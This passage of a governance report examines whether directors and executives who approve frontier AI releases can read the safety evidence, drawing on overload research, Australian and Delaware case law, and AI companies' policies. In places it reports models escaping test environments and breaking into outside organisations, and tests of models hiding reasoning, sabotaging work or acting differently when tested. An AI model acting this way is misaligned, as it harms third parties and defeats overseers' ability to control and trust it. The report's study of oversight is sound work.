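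The most common distraction by far was a falling share price at another company. This weakens the evidence, because a poor director could harm both companies at once. Masulis and Zhang therefore repeated the analysis using only personal events and events unrelated to poor performance, and got consistent results. They also cite Hauser (2018), who studied the reverse case, in which directors lost a board seat because of a merger and so had more time for their other boards, and also concluded that busy directors reduce a company's value.

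Renjie and Verwijmeren (2020), in *Director attention and firm value*, treated directors as distracted when there was upheaval in an unrelated industry where they held another board seat. Distracted directors attended fewer meetings, and their companies became less active and lost value.

None of these studies observed what directors read. Distraction also reduces time for meetings, phone calls and thinking, so the results do not show how much an extra hour of reading helps. Masulis and Zhang suggest that distracted directors find it harder to gather information and so rely more on what managers provide. If so, a distracted person approving an AI model would rely more on the summary.

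### Why extra pages and lost hours can do the same harm

Overload can explain both the experiments, which suggest that giving people more to consider can make their decisions worse, and the studies of directors, which suggest that paying less attention makes things worse. People are overloaded when they have more information to process than they can handle in the time available. An approver can therefore be overloaded by a longer pack, or by a crisis elsewhere that leaves less time to read it.

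For example, take an approver who reads 15 pages an hour, within the range estimated earlier for dense technical papers:

| Situation | Pages to read | Hours needed | Hours available | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pack, no distraction | 60 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Longer pack | 240 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Short pack, crisis at another company | 60 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The approver falls as far behind on the reading with the longer pack as in the crisis. If the extra 180 pages are mostly irrelevant, the longer pack may be worse, because the approver must also spend time deciding what to skip.

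Two studies support this explanation. In a business simulation by Iselin (1989), people who received more varied information had time to deal with it. They took longer to decide but earned as much profit as the others. Impink and colleagues (2021) found that professional financial analysts' forecasts agreed more closely when the analysts had more time for each company.

Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, though. Few of the accounting experiments limited how long people could take, and in some of those without a limit, people still used the information less well. People can keep only so many considerations in mind at once, however long they have. Giving an approver more time would therefore solve only part of the problem.

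### Does this apply to someone reading one decisive document?

The most serious objection is that these experiments have little to do with reading safety evidence. Accountants who predict bankruptcy from eight ratios are weighing similar numbers, none of which settles the question, whereas an approver may need to find a single fact that settles it. Examples include the transcript that revealed a motive for concealment in the invented log-tampering case and the unclassified hazards in the Nimrod safety case. Experiments on financial ratios can't show that people are better off without facts like these.

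Heuer, who generally doubted the value of extra information, made a similar distinction. He wrote that more detail about factors an analyst has already considered seldom changes the accuracy of a judgement, but information that reveals a new factor, or shows that the analyst was wrong about an important one, can improve accuracy a great deal. Casey's loan officers fit this pattern if they learned something from the full financial statements that the ratios did not show.

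The inverted U can't supply a page limit for safety evidence, so the objection is correct on that point. It is a much less convincing reason to send approvers everything, because they don't know beforehand which document is decisive. In the invented case, the revealing transcript was one of 2,000. Someone with a few hours to read would almost certainly miss it, and every harmless transcript added would make it harder to find.

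Irrelevant detail can also distort how people use the facts they find. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, a dissertation on sports forecasts, found that people who first thought about the details of a game gave less weight to the information that predicted the winner, presumably because the details were fresher in their minds.

The problem persists when experts read ordinary prose. Oskamp (1965) gave 32 people, including clinical psychologists, a real patient's life history in four instalments. They answered the same multiple-choice questions about him after each one. From the first instalment to the last, their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have scored 20%. In accounting, Arnold and colleagues (2000) found that experience did not reduce bias in complex cases with a lot of information.

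Oskamp's case history may not have contained the answers, in which case no reader could have done much better. A safety file can contain a decisive answer, so an approver who knew which pages to look at and had time to question the people who ran the test would be in a much better position than Oskamp's psychologists. Approvers might not have that advantage if they received the whole file a few days before the release date.

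## What does company law expect directors to read?

Directors have to read and understand a document before they approve it, and courts do not accept its length as an excuse. For most other information, directors can rely on managers and experts unless something suggests that it is wrong or incomplete. In the best-known Australian and Delaware cases, judges did not expect directors to read the primary evidence on which their papers were based.

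Directors have a duty to be informed, but they also have a right to rely on others. They need to check enough to supervise managers without redoing the managers' work. Judges decide how much checking is enough, usually after a company has got into serious trouble. Australian judges have dealt most directly with oversized board packs. Delaware law matters because many large American companies have their legal home there, including Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company.

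Australia's Corporations Act holds directors to the care and diligence of a reasonable person in the same position. It also presumes that they acted reasonably if they relied on an employee, a professional adviser or a board committee, as Chief Justice Bell of New South Wales explains in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The presumption applies only if directors have good grounds to think the employee competent or the subject within the adviser's expertise, and make an "independent assessment" of what they are told.

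### The Centro accounts

In 2007, the Australian shopping-centre group Centro published accounts for its two listed entities that wrongly showed about A$2 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. The accounts also failed to disclose guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group had given after the end of the financial year.

In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), Justice John Middleton found that all seven directors had breached their duties by approving these accounts. Six were non-executives, including the chair, Brian Healey, and the seventh was the chief executive. Middleton also found the chief financial officer, who was not a director, in breach.

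The directors said they had relied on capable managers and on outside auditors, who had also missed the errors. They also pointed to the volume and complexity of their papers. Middleton accepted that directors can have others prepare the accounts, but the law requires the board itself to approve them. The directors already knew about the debts and needed only basic financial knowledge to see that the accounts misclassified them.

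Middleton answered the complaint about volume by saying that "a board can control the information it receives". The penalties were light. The non-executives received only a formal finding of breach, while the chief executive paid A$30,000 and the chief financial officer was banned from managing companies for two years.

Accounts are themselves summaries of thousands of transactions. Middleton expected the directors to read them closely and compare them with what they already knew. His reasoning did not depend on anyone checking the loan agreements or ledgers behind the accounts.

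*AI in the boardroom*, an article by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, places Centro in a line of cases that includes James Hardie. The directors of James Hardie, a building-materials company, had approved a misleading public statement about money for asbestos victims, and in 2012 Australia's highest court upheld findings that the non-executives had breached their duties. In both cases, the document the board was asked to approve was itself faulty.

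### What Star Entertainment's directors were told

The Star Entertainment Group runs casinos in Australia. Some of its biggest customers were junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino. The largest was Suncity, whose gamblers accounted for about A$5.9 billion of turnover at Star in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*. In December 2022, ASIC sued 11 of Star's current and former directors and officers over how they handled money laundering and other criminal risks.

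The evidence showed that much of the information held by managers never reached the board. HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, describes what managers had and what the non-executive directors received.

| Subject | What managers had | What reached the non-executives |
|---|---|---|
| A junket operator, Mr Qin | A background check noting his reported detention in China in 2012 over alleged money laundering | The check itself, in an appendix within a 235-page pack, with nothing in the main paper pointing to it |
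| Controls on junkets | Reports by the accountancy firm KPMG that rated the money laundering risk "high" and found no documented risk assessment for junkets | A summary that left out the deficiencies, and an assurance that managers had agreed on what to do |
| Suncity's private gaming room | Reports of large amounts of cash and of improper exchanges of cash for chips | A long paper with a subtle reference to compliance "concerns" |
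| Suncity's criminal links | A Hong Kong Jockey Club report linking it to "a number of criminal enterprises" | Nothing from the general counsel, who had the report |

The general counsel, Paula Martin, had also removed information about Suncity and its head, Alvin Chau, from a colleague's draft board paper. Separately, Star misled its bank about withdrawals on China UnionPay cards, which customers used to gamble although the card company prohibited it. ASIC put these withdrawals at more than A$900 million between 2013 and 2019.

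Justice Michael Lee gave judgment on 5 March 2026. According to *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026), ASIC proved four of its seven claims against the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and all three against Martin. It lost against all seven non-executive directors.

### Why the non-executives won

The non-executives argued that their packs were too long to absorb. Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* reports that the packs ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived only minutes before a meeting. Lee rejected the argument. According to the judgment's official summary, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)*, directors cannot rely on "an inability to cope with the volume of information".

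The directors won for other reasons. Part of ASIC's case concerned two resolutions, in November 2017 and February 2018, that raised the credit limits of Qin and Chau. Both men were long-standing customers, and the directors had recent reasons to trust Star's controls. An independent report commissioned by the casino regulator had found the controls adequate in 2016, and a compliance review by Australia's financial crime agency had gone well in 2017. Lee concluded that a reasonable director could have treated the resolutions as credit decisions and expected managers to raise any serious concern about the customers.

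ASIC also argued that directors who had asked more questions would have uncovered more warning signs and acted on them. Lee found this illogical, because what a director would have learned by asking does not show that a reasonable director would have asked. He thought hindsight had distorted the case.

ASIC also made its own case harder by accusing the executives of keeping information from the board while accusing the board of failing to act on that information. Stronger proof of the first charge weakened the second. The non-executive directors chose not to give evidence, so ASIC had to prove its case from documents.

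So the directors lost the argument about volume but were not liable for missing a warning that was in their pack. Reading the 235 pages that contained the check on Qin would have taken 11 to 21 hours at the 11 to 22 pages an hour estimated earlier for dense technical papers. Centro's directors had approved a document whose errors were apparent from reading it. Here, the warning was in an appendix that nobody had pointed out, and the pack arrived after the vote on Qin's credit.

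Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, wrote that clearing the directors "did not involve any endorsement" of how they had governed. He had seen little sign that they were vigilant or had enquiring minds. The minutes did not show them pressing managers with difficult questions, much as ASIC had found at other companies in its 2019 review.

Bekier and Martin were in a different position because they knew what was missing. Bekier had information suggesting that the risks were higher than the board papers indicated, so he should have told the other directors. Martin argued that she reported only to Bekier and that her duties as an officer covered only her work as company secretary. Lee held that her duties covered all her roles and that Bekier's knowledge did not excuse her silence. She did not have to recommend that Star drop Suncity,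 but she had to tell the board what she knew.

ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* reports that the court ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. Martin received a A$400,000 penalty and a seven-year ban, and the court ordered both to contribute to ASIC's costs. Two other executives had already settled, with penalties of A$180,000 and A$60,000 and shorter bans.

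The findings against the two executives, Bekier and Martin, could still change because both filed notices of appeal on 14 July 2026. ASIC's announcement gave no timetable. *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Martin disputes the finding that a reasonable officer in her position had to inform the board. ASIC has said it will not appeal the dismissal of its case against the non-executives.

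### Oversized packs and private AI summaries

Lee used the case to criticise board packs in general. They had once been "a modest bundle of papers" but now resembled "an electronic publishing project", with summaries of summaries on top of detailed papers and appendices (both quotations are from *AI and board reporting*, by the Australian Institute of Company Directors). Lee suspected that the self-protection described earlier was partly to blame.

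According to the Governance Institute of Australia, he also accepted that no rational person could properly evaluate every page in the time available. Directors therefore read what looks central, skim the rest and assume that someone would have highlighted anything alarming. That concession seems hard to reconcile with his refusal to accept volume as an excuse. The two views are consistent only if the board fails earlier, by letting managers keep sending packs that nobody can read. Lee quoted Middleton's remark about controlling information and said it had "fallen on deaf ears" (Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context*).

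*The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the judgment as the first in Australia to consider AI in the boardroom. Lee thought it would be "jejune to deny" that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. He thought they could properly use it to manage long board packs, provided that the board adopts a formal policy and nobody uses it "in the shadows". But directors still have to read the material themselves and cannot leave AI to decide what is significant.

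Nobody in the case had used AI to read board papers, so these remarks do not bind later courts. The law firm Maddocks describes Lee as encouraging about AI, while another firm, HSF Kramer, stresses the duty to read in person.

Bell notes that the Australian presumption of reasonable reliance may not protect directors who depend on AI summaries, because it covers information from people and an AI system is not legally a person. Directors may also be unable to assess an AI system's output independently if they cannot find out how it reached its answer. An employee can use AI to prepare a paper, but the director may then need grounds to believe that the employee uses it competently. Bell suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI and how they checked the result.

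Bell made these comments in a lecture and deliberately left many questions open. He also discussed the opposite possibility, raised by several academics, that directors might one day have to use AI to be properly informed. He thought a duty to search everything available could go too far, and that a board should ask whether it has enough reliable information to decide.

A director who asks a chatbot whether a warning in a risk report matters could also create evidence that is later used against them. Bell describes *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a 2026 Delaware case in which the head of a video game company followed ChatGPT's advice on escaping a payment of up to $250 million. He later deleted the chat logs, but the AI's answers still became evidence against him.

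### Delaware's protection for reliance

Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence.

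Delaware judges are also reluctant to decide how much a board should have read. In a 1989 case about the RJR Nabisco takeover, which Bell cites, the court treated how much information to gather as a business judgement that courts are poorly equipped to make.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows the limit of this tolerance. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, agreed to sell it after a two-hour meeting. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, spoke for 20 minutes. The directors had no written valuation, had not read the merger agreement and did not ask how he had arrived at the price of $55 a share.

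In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company, although the price was well above the market price. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, but the court held that the chief executive's talk did not count as a report because he barely knew the terms of the agreement he was describing. Directors of an AI company could have the same problem if they approved a release after a short talk by an executive who had not read the risk report.

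The decision alarmed directors, and in 1986 Delaware changed its law so that companies could protect them from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies have adopted this protection. It doesn't cover bad faith, so shareholders seeking damages from directors now usually have to show something worse than carelessness.

One way to show bad faith is to prove that directors made no real attempt to monitor a serious risk, or knowingly ignored warnings about it. The duty to monitor comes from the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Claims under *Caremark* rarely succeeded, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened them. That case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people.

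According to the shareholders, Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety and no regular process for telling directors about it. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board minutes contained no sign that directors had heard of them. The company followed some food safety rules, and managers discussed operations with the board. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, saying this was not enough because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

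The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not discuss it regularly. They also alleged that, after the first crash, directors accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe. The court let the claims against the directors go forward, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

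Neither case went to trial on these allegations. At that early stage a judge assumes the shareholders' account is true, so the decisions show what would count as a breach but do not establish what the directors did. The standard is also low. A board with a safety committee, regular reports and minutes of its discussions would probably meet it, even if every report was a summary.

### What this means in practice

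Directors' clearest obligation is to read what they are asked to approve. If an AI company's board formally approves a risk report, a court might expect directors to have read all of it, by analogy with Centro's accounts. The expectation would probably be weaker if the board approved only a one-page resolution and received the report as background. The Centro analogy is imperfect because Australian law specifically makes directors responsible for accounts.

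Boards also have to control how information reaches them. A board could set a page limit, require managers to put the most serious findings first, and refuse to decide on papers that arrive on the morning of the decision. Lee gave the chair and the company secretary a particular responsibility for this. Under the Delaware oversight cases, reports on a central risk should also arrive on a regular schedule, not only when managers choose to send them.

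Directors who know of a warning sign can take less on trust. They have to ask questions and may have to look at the evidence behind the summary. In the invented case of log tampering, a director would normally be entitled to believe the reported fall, but one who knew that the retest used shorter tasks would have a reason to ask for more results.

None of these cases sets a minimum number of hours or requires directors to match the staff's expertise. A board can make a decision that turns out badly without breaking the law. Directors can also comply with the law while knowing very little, as Star's non-executives did, because courts judge whether they behaved acceptably given what they knew. Legal compliance is therefore a weak test of whether approvers understand the evidence.

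Adding legal duties may not help if directors have no more time to perform them. *Board Overload (2026)*, a law article, finds that directors' responsibilities have expanded dramatically while board size and meeting frequency have stayed relatively fixed. However, the British research described earlier found more frequent meetings.

### How far the cases reach AI companies

Delaware's cases apply more directly than Australia's to the main American AI developers, because Australian judgments don't bind the boards of Delaware companies. Lee's reasoning may still be a useful guide. He called a casino a "singularly high-risk context" that demands more of its directors, and Ashurst expects the same approach in other high-risk industries. A company that warns that its product could help someone build a biological weapon would seem to be in such an industry.

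Model safety also looks "mission critical" in the sense used in *Marchand*, but this may not be enough for shareholders to win. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a major cyberattack. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but the shareholders had not shown that the company broke the law or that its directors acted in bad faith. Food and aircraft safety have detailed legal rules. A claim over a catastrophic AI risk without such rules would be harder to bring, although AI-specific laws could make it easier.

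Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. This partly answers the objection that boards need only consider shareholders. But members of the public cannot enforce that balance in court, so lawsuits would still mostly come from shareholders after the company had lost money.

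The executives who decide on a release may face more legal risk than the board. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty to monitor risks within their responsibilities and report warning signs upward. At Star, the people who paid penalties were executives who knew about serious risks and did not pass them on. An AI company's chief executive or safety officer could be in a similar position if they knew that a favourable test result depended on easier tasks and let the board read only the result.

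## How much evidence does a frontier AI decision rest on, and how long do approvers have?

Anthropic's two main risk reports of 2026 are 104 and 186 pages long, and the test records supporting them would fill well over 100,000 pages. Company policies name the people who must receive such reports but don't set a minimum reading time. No AI company appears to have published how many hours its approvers spend on a decision.

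### Who approves and who is told

Executives make most of these decisions. Boards and trustees can sometimes stop them, but often hear about them afterwards.

| Decision | Who decides or can stop it | Who else takes part or is told |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic approves a risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, afterwards |
| Anthropic approves a risk report that depends heavily on comparisons with competitors | The same two executives, the board and the trust | Outside reviewers, in some cases |
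| Anthropic changes its safety policy | Board | Trust, consulted |
| Anthropic chooses outside reviewers | Trust | Board, consulted |
| OpenAI releases a model | Chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can delay or halt the release | Internal safety group, which makes a recommendation |
| Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability | An internal council | Safety staff, who prepare the case |

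The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's safety policy. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, this officer and the chief executive see their colleagues' criticism and any outside comments that have arrived by the time they decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's outside trustees, later get the report and the criticism, but the policy doesn't require that they also get the outside comments.

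Anthropic may argue that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if this argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read an earlier version of the policy as giving them a veto over big advances in capability. In the current version, the need for their approval depends on which argument Anthropic makes, so a very capable model would not require it by itself.

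Part-time directors and trustees would therefore have to decide the hardest cases. They would probably also have more to read, because the policy adds four subjects to such reports, including how competitors' models and safeguards compare.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each release. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant release decisions, but the policy doesn't list what the officer must read before each one.

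OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which overlaps with the 2025 Preparedness Framework described earlier and is meant to satisfy European and Californian rules. It commits OpenAI to writing down why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and in what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop holding. A list of those conditions could help an approver see which assumptions are most worth checking. Under the framework, material changes to its rules go to two groups of directors, but it doesn't mention sending them the reports on individual models.

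One of those groups is the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the committee's power to require safety measures, including halting a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, points out that the contract behind this power is secret, so outsiders can't tell which "safety and security" decisions need the committee's consent.

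Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had held up others by requesting more data before a final review. This suggests that the committee sometimes wants more evidence than it first receives. Kolter did not say how many models it had passed without delay, so his testimony can't be compared with the rates of challenge that ASIC found on Australian risk committees.

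OpenAI changed its procedures several times in the second half of 2026. In August, it announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework because its new model, Astra, was close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment test, which checks for harmful or deceptive behaviour, before more staff could use it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required a review before staff use a model and another before the public does, so reviewers make at least two decisions for each released model.

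Google DeepMind already used safety cases. Under its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the company could release a model that had reached a critical capability level to the general public only after a "corporate governance body" judged its safety case adequate. The framework gave internal councils as examples and assigned no approval role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

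### How long the documents are

Anthropic's risk reports offer the clearest page counts.

| Document | Date | Length | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage Risk Report | 10 February 2026 | More than 50 pages | One risk, mainly one model (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Risk Report | February 2026 | 104 pages | Four risks, all models |
| Risk Report | 14 August 2026 | 186 pages | Three groups of risks, models in use by 15 July |

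These lengths can't simply be added together. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* and the sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month make the same claims in the same order, so someone who had read one would read the other faster. But almost all of the August report's 186 pages were meaningfully new, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The August report is 79% longer than February's, but two reports are too few to establish a trend.

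In February, 45 pages covered sabotage by AI models and only five covered the risk from automated research. The summary of findings is also five pages long and is mostly a table with a column for each risk. An approver who read only the summary would learn that Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", but would see little of the argument for that rating.

System cards add to this reading. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was 120 pages. If the company's 2026 cards are of similar length, an approver would have about 300 pages to read for a single release, counting one card and the latest risk report.

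Anthropic also published a separate report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), in April 2026 and corrected it three days later. According to the changelog, the company had tested its monitoring system by attacking one key component, not the full system. The distinction matters to anyone relying on the monitoring, and even a careful reader of the first version could easily have missed it.

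### What lies beneath the reports

The reports condense many kinds of evidence. For the sabotage chapter alone, Anthropic examined whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, whether it can hide information in its reasoning, and whether it has the skills to sabotage work unnoticed. It also ran exercises with models that researchers had trained to misbehave. With several such tests for each major risk, the total for one model is probably in the dozens, though this is a guess.

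Test transcripts are much longer than the reports. In one set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, according to Mowshowitz. The company discovered three break-ins at real organisations only when it reviewed its records after a similar incident at OpenAI. At one page per run, compared with the 20 assumed in the invented log-tampering case, those records would be about 760 times as long as the August risk report.

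In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They carried out over 17,000 actions in a weekend-long attack. A director who wanted to check the company's account against the original material would have needed help from investigators or software.

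A company sometimes publishes a report before it has reviewed all the evidence, and approvers can't get a reliable summary of the part nobody has read. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts from one cybersecurity incident when it published the August report.

Other findings rest on very little material. METR reviewed the five-page section on automated research and found that the section's conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. An approver could probably read all 16 sets of answers in less time than it takes to read the section. Anthropic (2026) has acknowledged that it now needs more subjective judgement than it would like to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. When a conclusion depends on a survey like this, an approver may learn more by asking how the employees were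 chosen than by reading test results.

A report can also omit something important because its authors don't know about it or don't think to mention it. In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its main protections against the use of its models for biological weapons. The August report disclosed that the filters had not run on some traffic between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

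The gap had existed for about nine months when the February report came out. An approver who read all 104 pages would have learned how the filters worked, but apparently not that they were missing from those chats. A record of which traffic passed through the filters would have been more useful, but an approver would have had to know to ask for it.

The gap was easy to overlook even after Anthropic disclosed it. It appeared in the report's fourth section, and most press coverage led with something else. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), for example, emphasised an unreleased model and Anthropic's decision to raise its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Approvers short of time might focus on the same headline changes.

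Outside reviewers have seen some evidence that the public has not. METR's March 2026 review of the sabotage report drew on the system card, outside research, METR's own tests and nonpublic evidence from Anthropic (METR, 2026). In April, the trust gained the power to request an outside review, but it had not used that power for the August report, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk.

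### How much time approvers have

The two executives who approved Anthropic's August risk report could have had the complete text for roughly 30 days at most. The report describes the company's models and safeguards as of 15 July, so a full account could not have existed before then, and Anthropic published it on 14 August. Within those 30 days, the company also had to finish the draft, collect criticism and get the executives' approval. The executives may have read earlier drafts or sections, but they probably had the final version for much less than a month.

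Those 30 days apply to a periodic report. The time between a model being ready for testing and its release is harder to establish, and the best-known figures are old. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some people testing a newer OpenAI model had less than a week. Both figures are for testers. Approvers usually have less time because they have to wait for the testers' written results.

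In a more recent case, OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The company then gathered more evidence and ran further tests, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level. Anyone who had to agree to that conclusion was relying on evidence that was still arriving during those two weeks.

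Related decisions followed quickly. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the result for Astra. By late September it had also decided not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI then had to decide when to end a pause in training and testing its most capable models, which lasted from 20 September to 1 October. An approver involved in all of these decisions would have faced several major safety decisions in about six weeks, roughly the time between meetings for a board that meets eight times a year.

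Anthropic's decisions also come close together. By late summer 2026, the company had released at least six models that year, nearly one a month: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview (a limited release), Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 5. The August risk report did not cover Opus 5, which came out after 15 July, so the most recent report can be out of date for the newest model.

Anthropic's board had other safety work in the same months. The company issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July, and its rules require the board to approve every change. Some versions made only small clarifications, but the July version revised the threshold for automated research and reduced the number of employees guaranteed an unredacted risk report. A director would need to compare versions to understand what had changed.

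Anthropic has found that a fast schedule can weaken the evidence. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. In the same revision, it decided not to have the board approve tests in advance because the most accurate tests changed too often. Boards may be too slow for some technical decisions even when directors have time to read.

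Outside reviewers seem to get more time than approvers, but they often finish too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends them a risk report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The two executives have normally approved the report by then. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 12 March, 30 days after the report came out. The model was already in wide use. In late April, METR was still reviewing part of the February risk report. Anthropic says it will try to get outside reviews finished before the board and trust review a report. That would at least give directors an expert's questions to start from.

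There appears to be no public record of how often OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee meets, how long its meetings last or how many days before a meeting members receive the papers. Anthropic promises its trust "regular" briefings in its policy but does not specify how many.

The OpenAI committee's time seems limited. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, indicated at the Musk trial that the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 also run large companies.

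About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to trial coverage by Lopatto and Field (2026). If each works 40 hours a week, they work 8,000 hours a week in total, roughly what 33 directors would spend on board work in a year at Spencer Stuart's 2024 average. Much of that work never reaches an approver, and shouldn't, but a few part-time directors could check little of it without staff.

### What OpenAI's directors were told

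Former OpenAI directors have said that managers told them too little or told them things that were untrue, which is a more basic problem than long documents. Helen Toner, who left the board in 2023, said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

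Another former director, Tasha McCauley, said in testimony for the Musk trial that Altman had wrongly told people OpenAI's lawyers said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go before the company's internal safety board. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors linked Altman's brief removal in November 2023 to concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight by the board of directors.

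David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and misleading others about it (Piedmont Exedra). He was giving an opinion on governance, and he assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove these events took place.

These accounts come from people who had fallen out with Altman, and some evidence counts against them. A law firm that investigated his removal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the earlier board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. The events also predate OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so they are weak evidence of what its members receive now.

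If McCauley's account is right, a duty to read the safety evidence might have helped. Directors who had to see the review before a release would have noticed that there wasn't one, even if they could not have judged a review's technical content.

The Hugging Face incident raises a similar question about the current committee. In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that agents from separate test environments were communicating, but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told its members about the earlier signs. Many employees probably saw those signs as minor technical faults. A reading requirement limited to formal risk reports would not have alerted the committee to them.

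### What European and Californian rules require

Neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's frontier AI law requires an approver to read primary evidence. Both deal mainly with who is responsible for risk and what the company must document.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and how its internal governance ensures that this happens. The developer can choose who does the review. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes summaries of its risk assessments.

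The law affects boards most directly through its rules on employees who report dangers. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director could therefore learn of a problem in an employee's own words, without the usual layers of summary. Anthropic's policy also provides for quarterly updates to its board on reported breaches of the policy, though these updates may be only summaries.

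The European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow it are expected to assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and to make sure that those responsible have enough staff, money and access to information. OpenAI has given this role to the board of its Irish subsidiary. The code doesn't set a number of hours for the overseers' review or describe what they should read.

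Companies that sign the code must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a serious risk, and supply more samples if the office asks. The office can therefore expect to receive some of the primary evidence, but the code lets each company decide whether its own directors see the same transcripts.

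## How many pages of primary evidence can an approver absorb?

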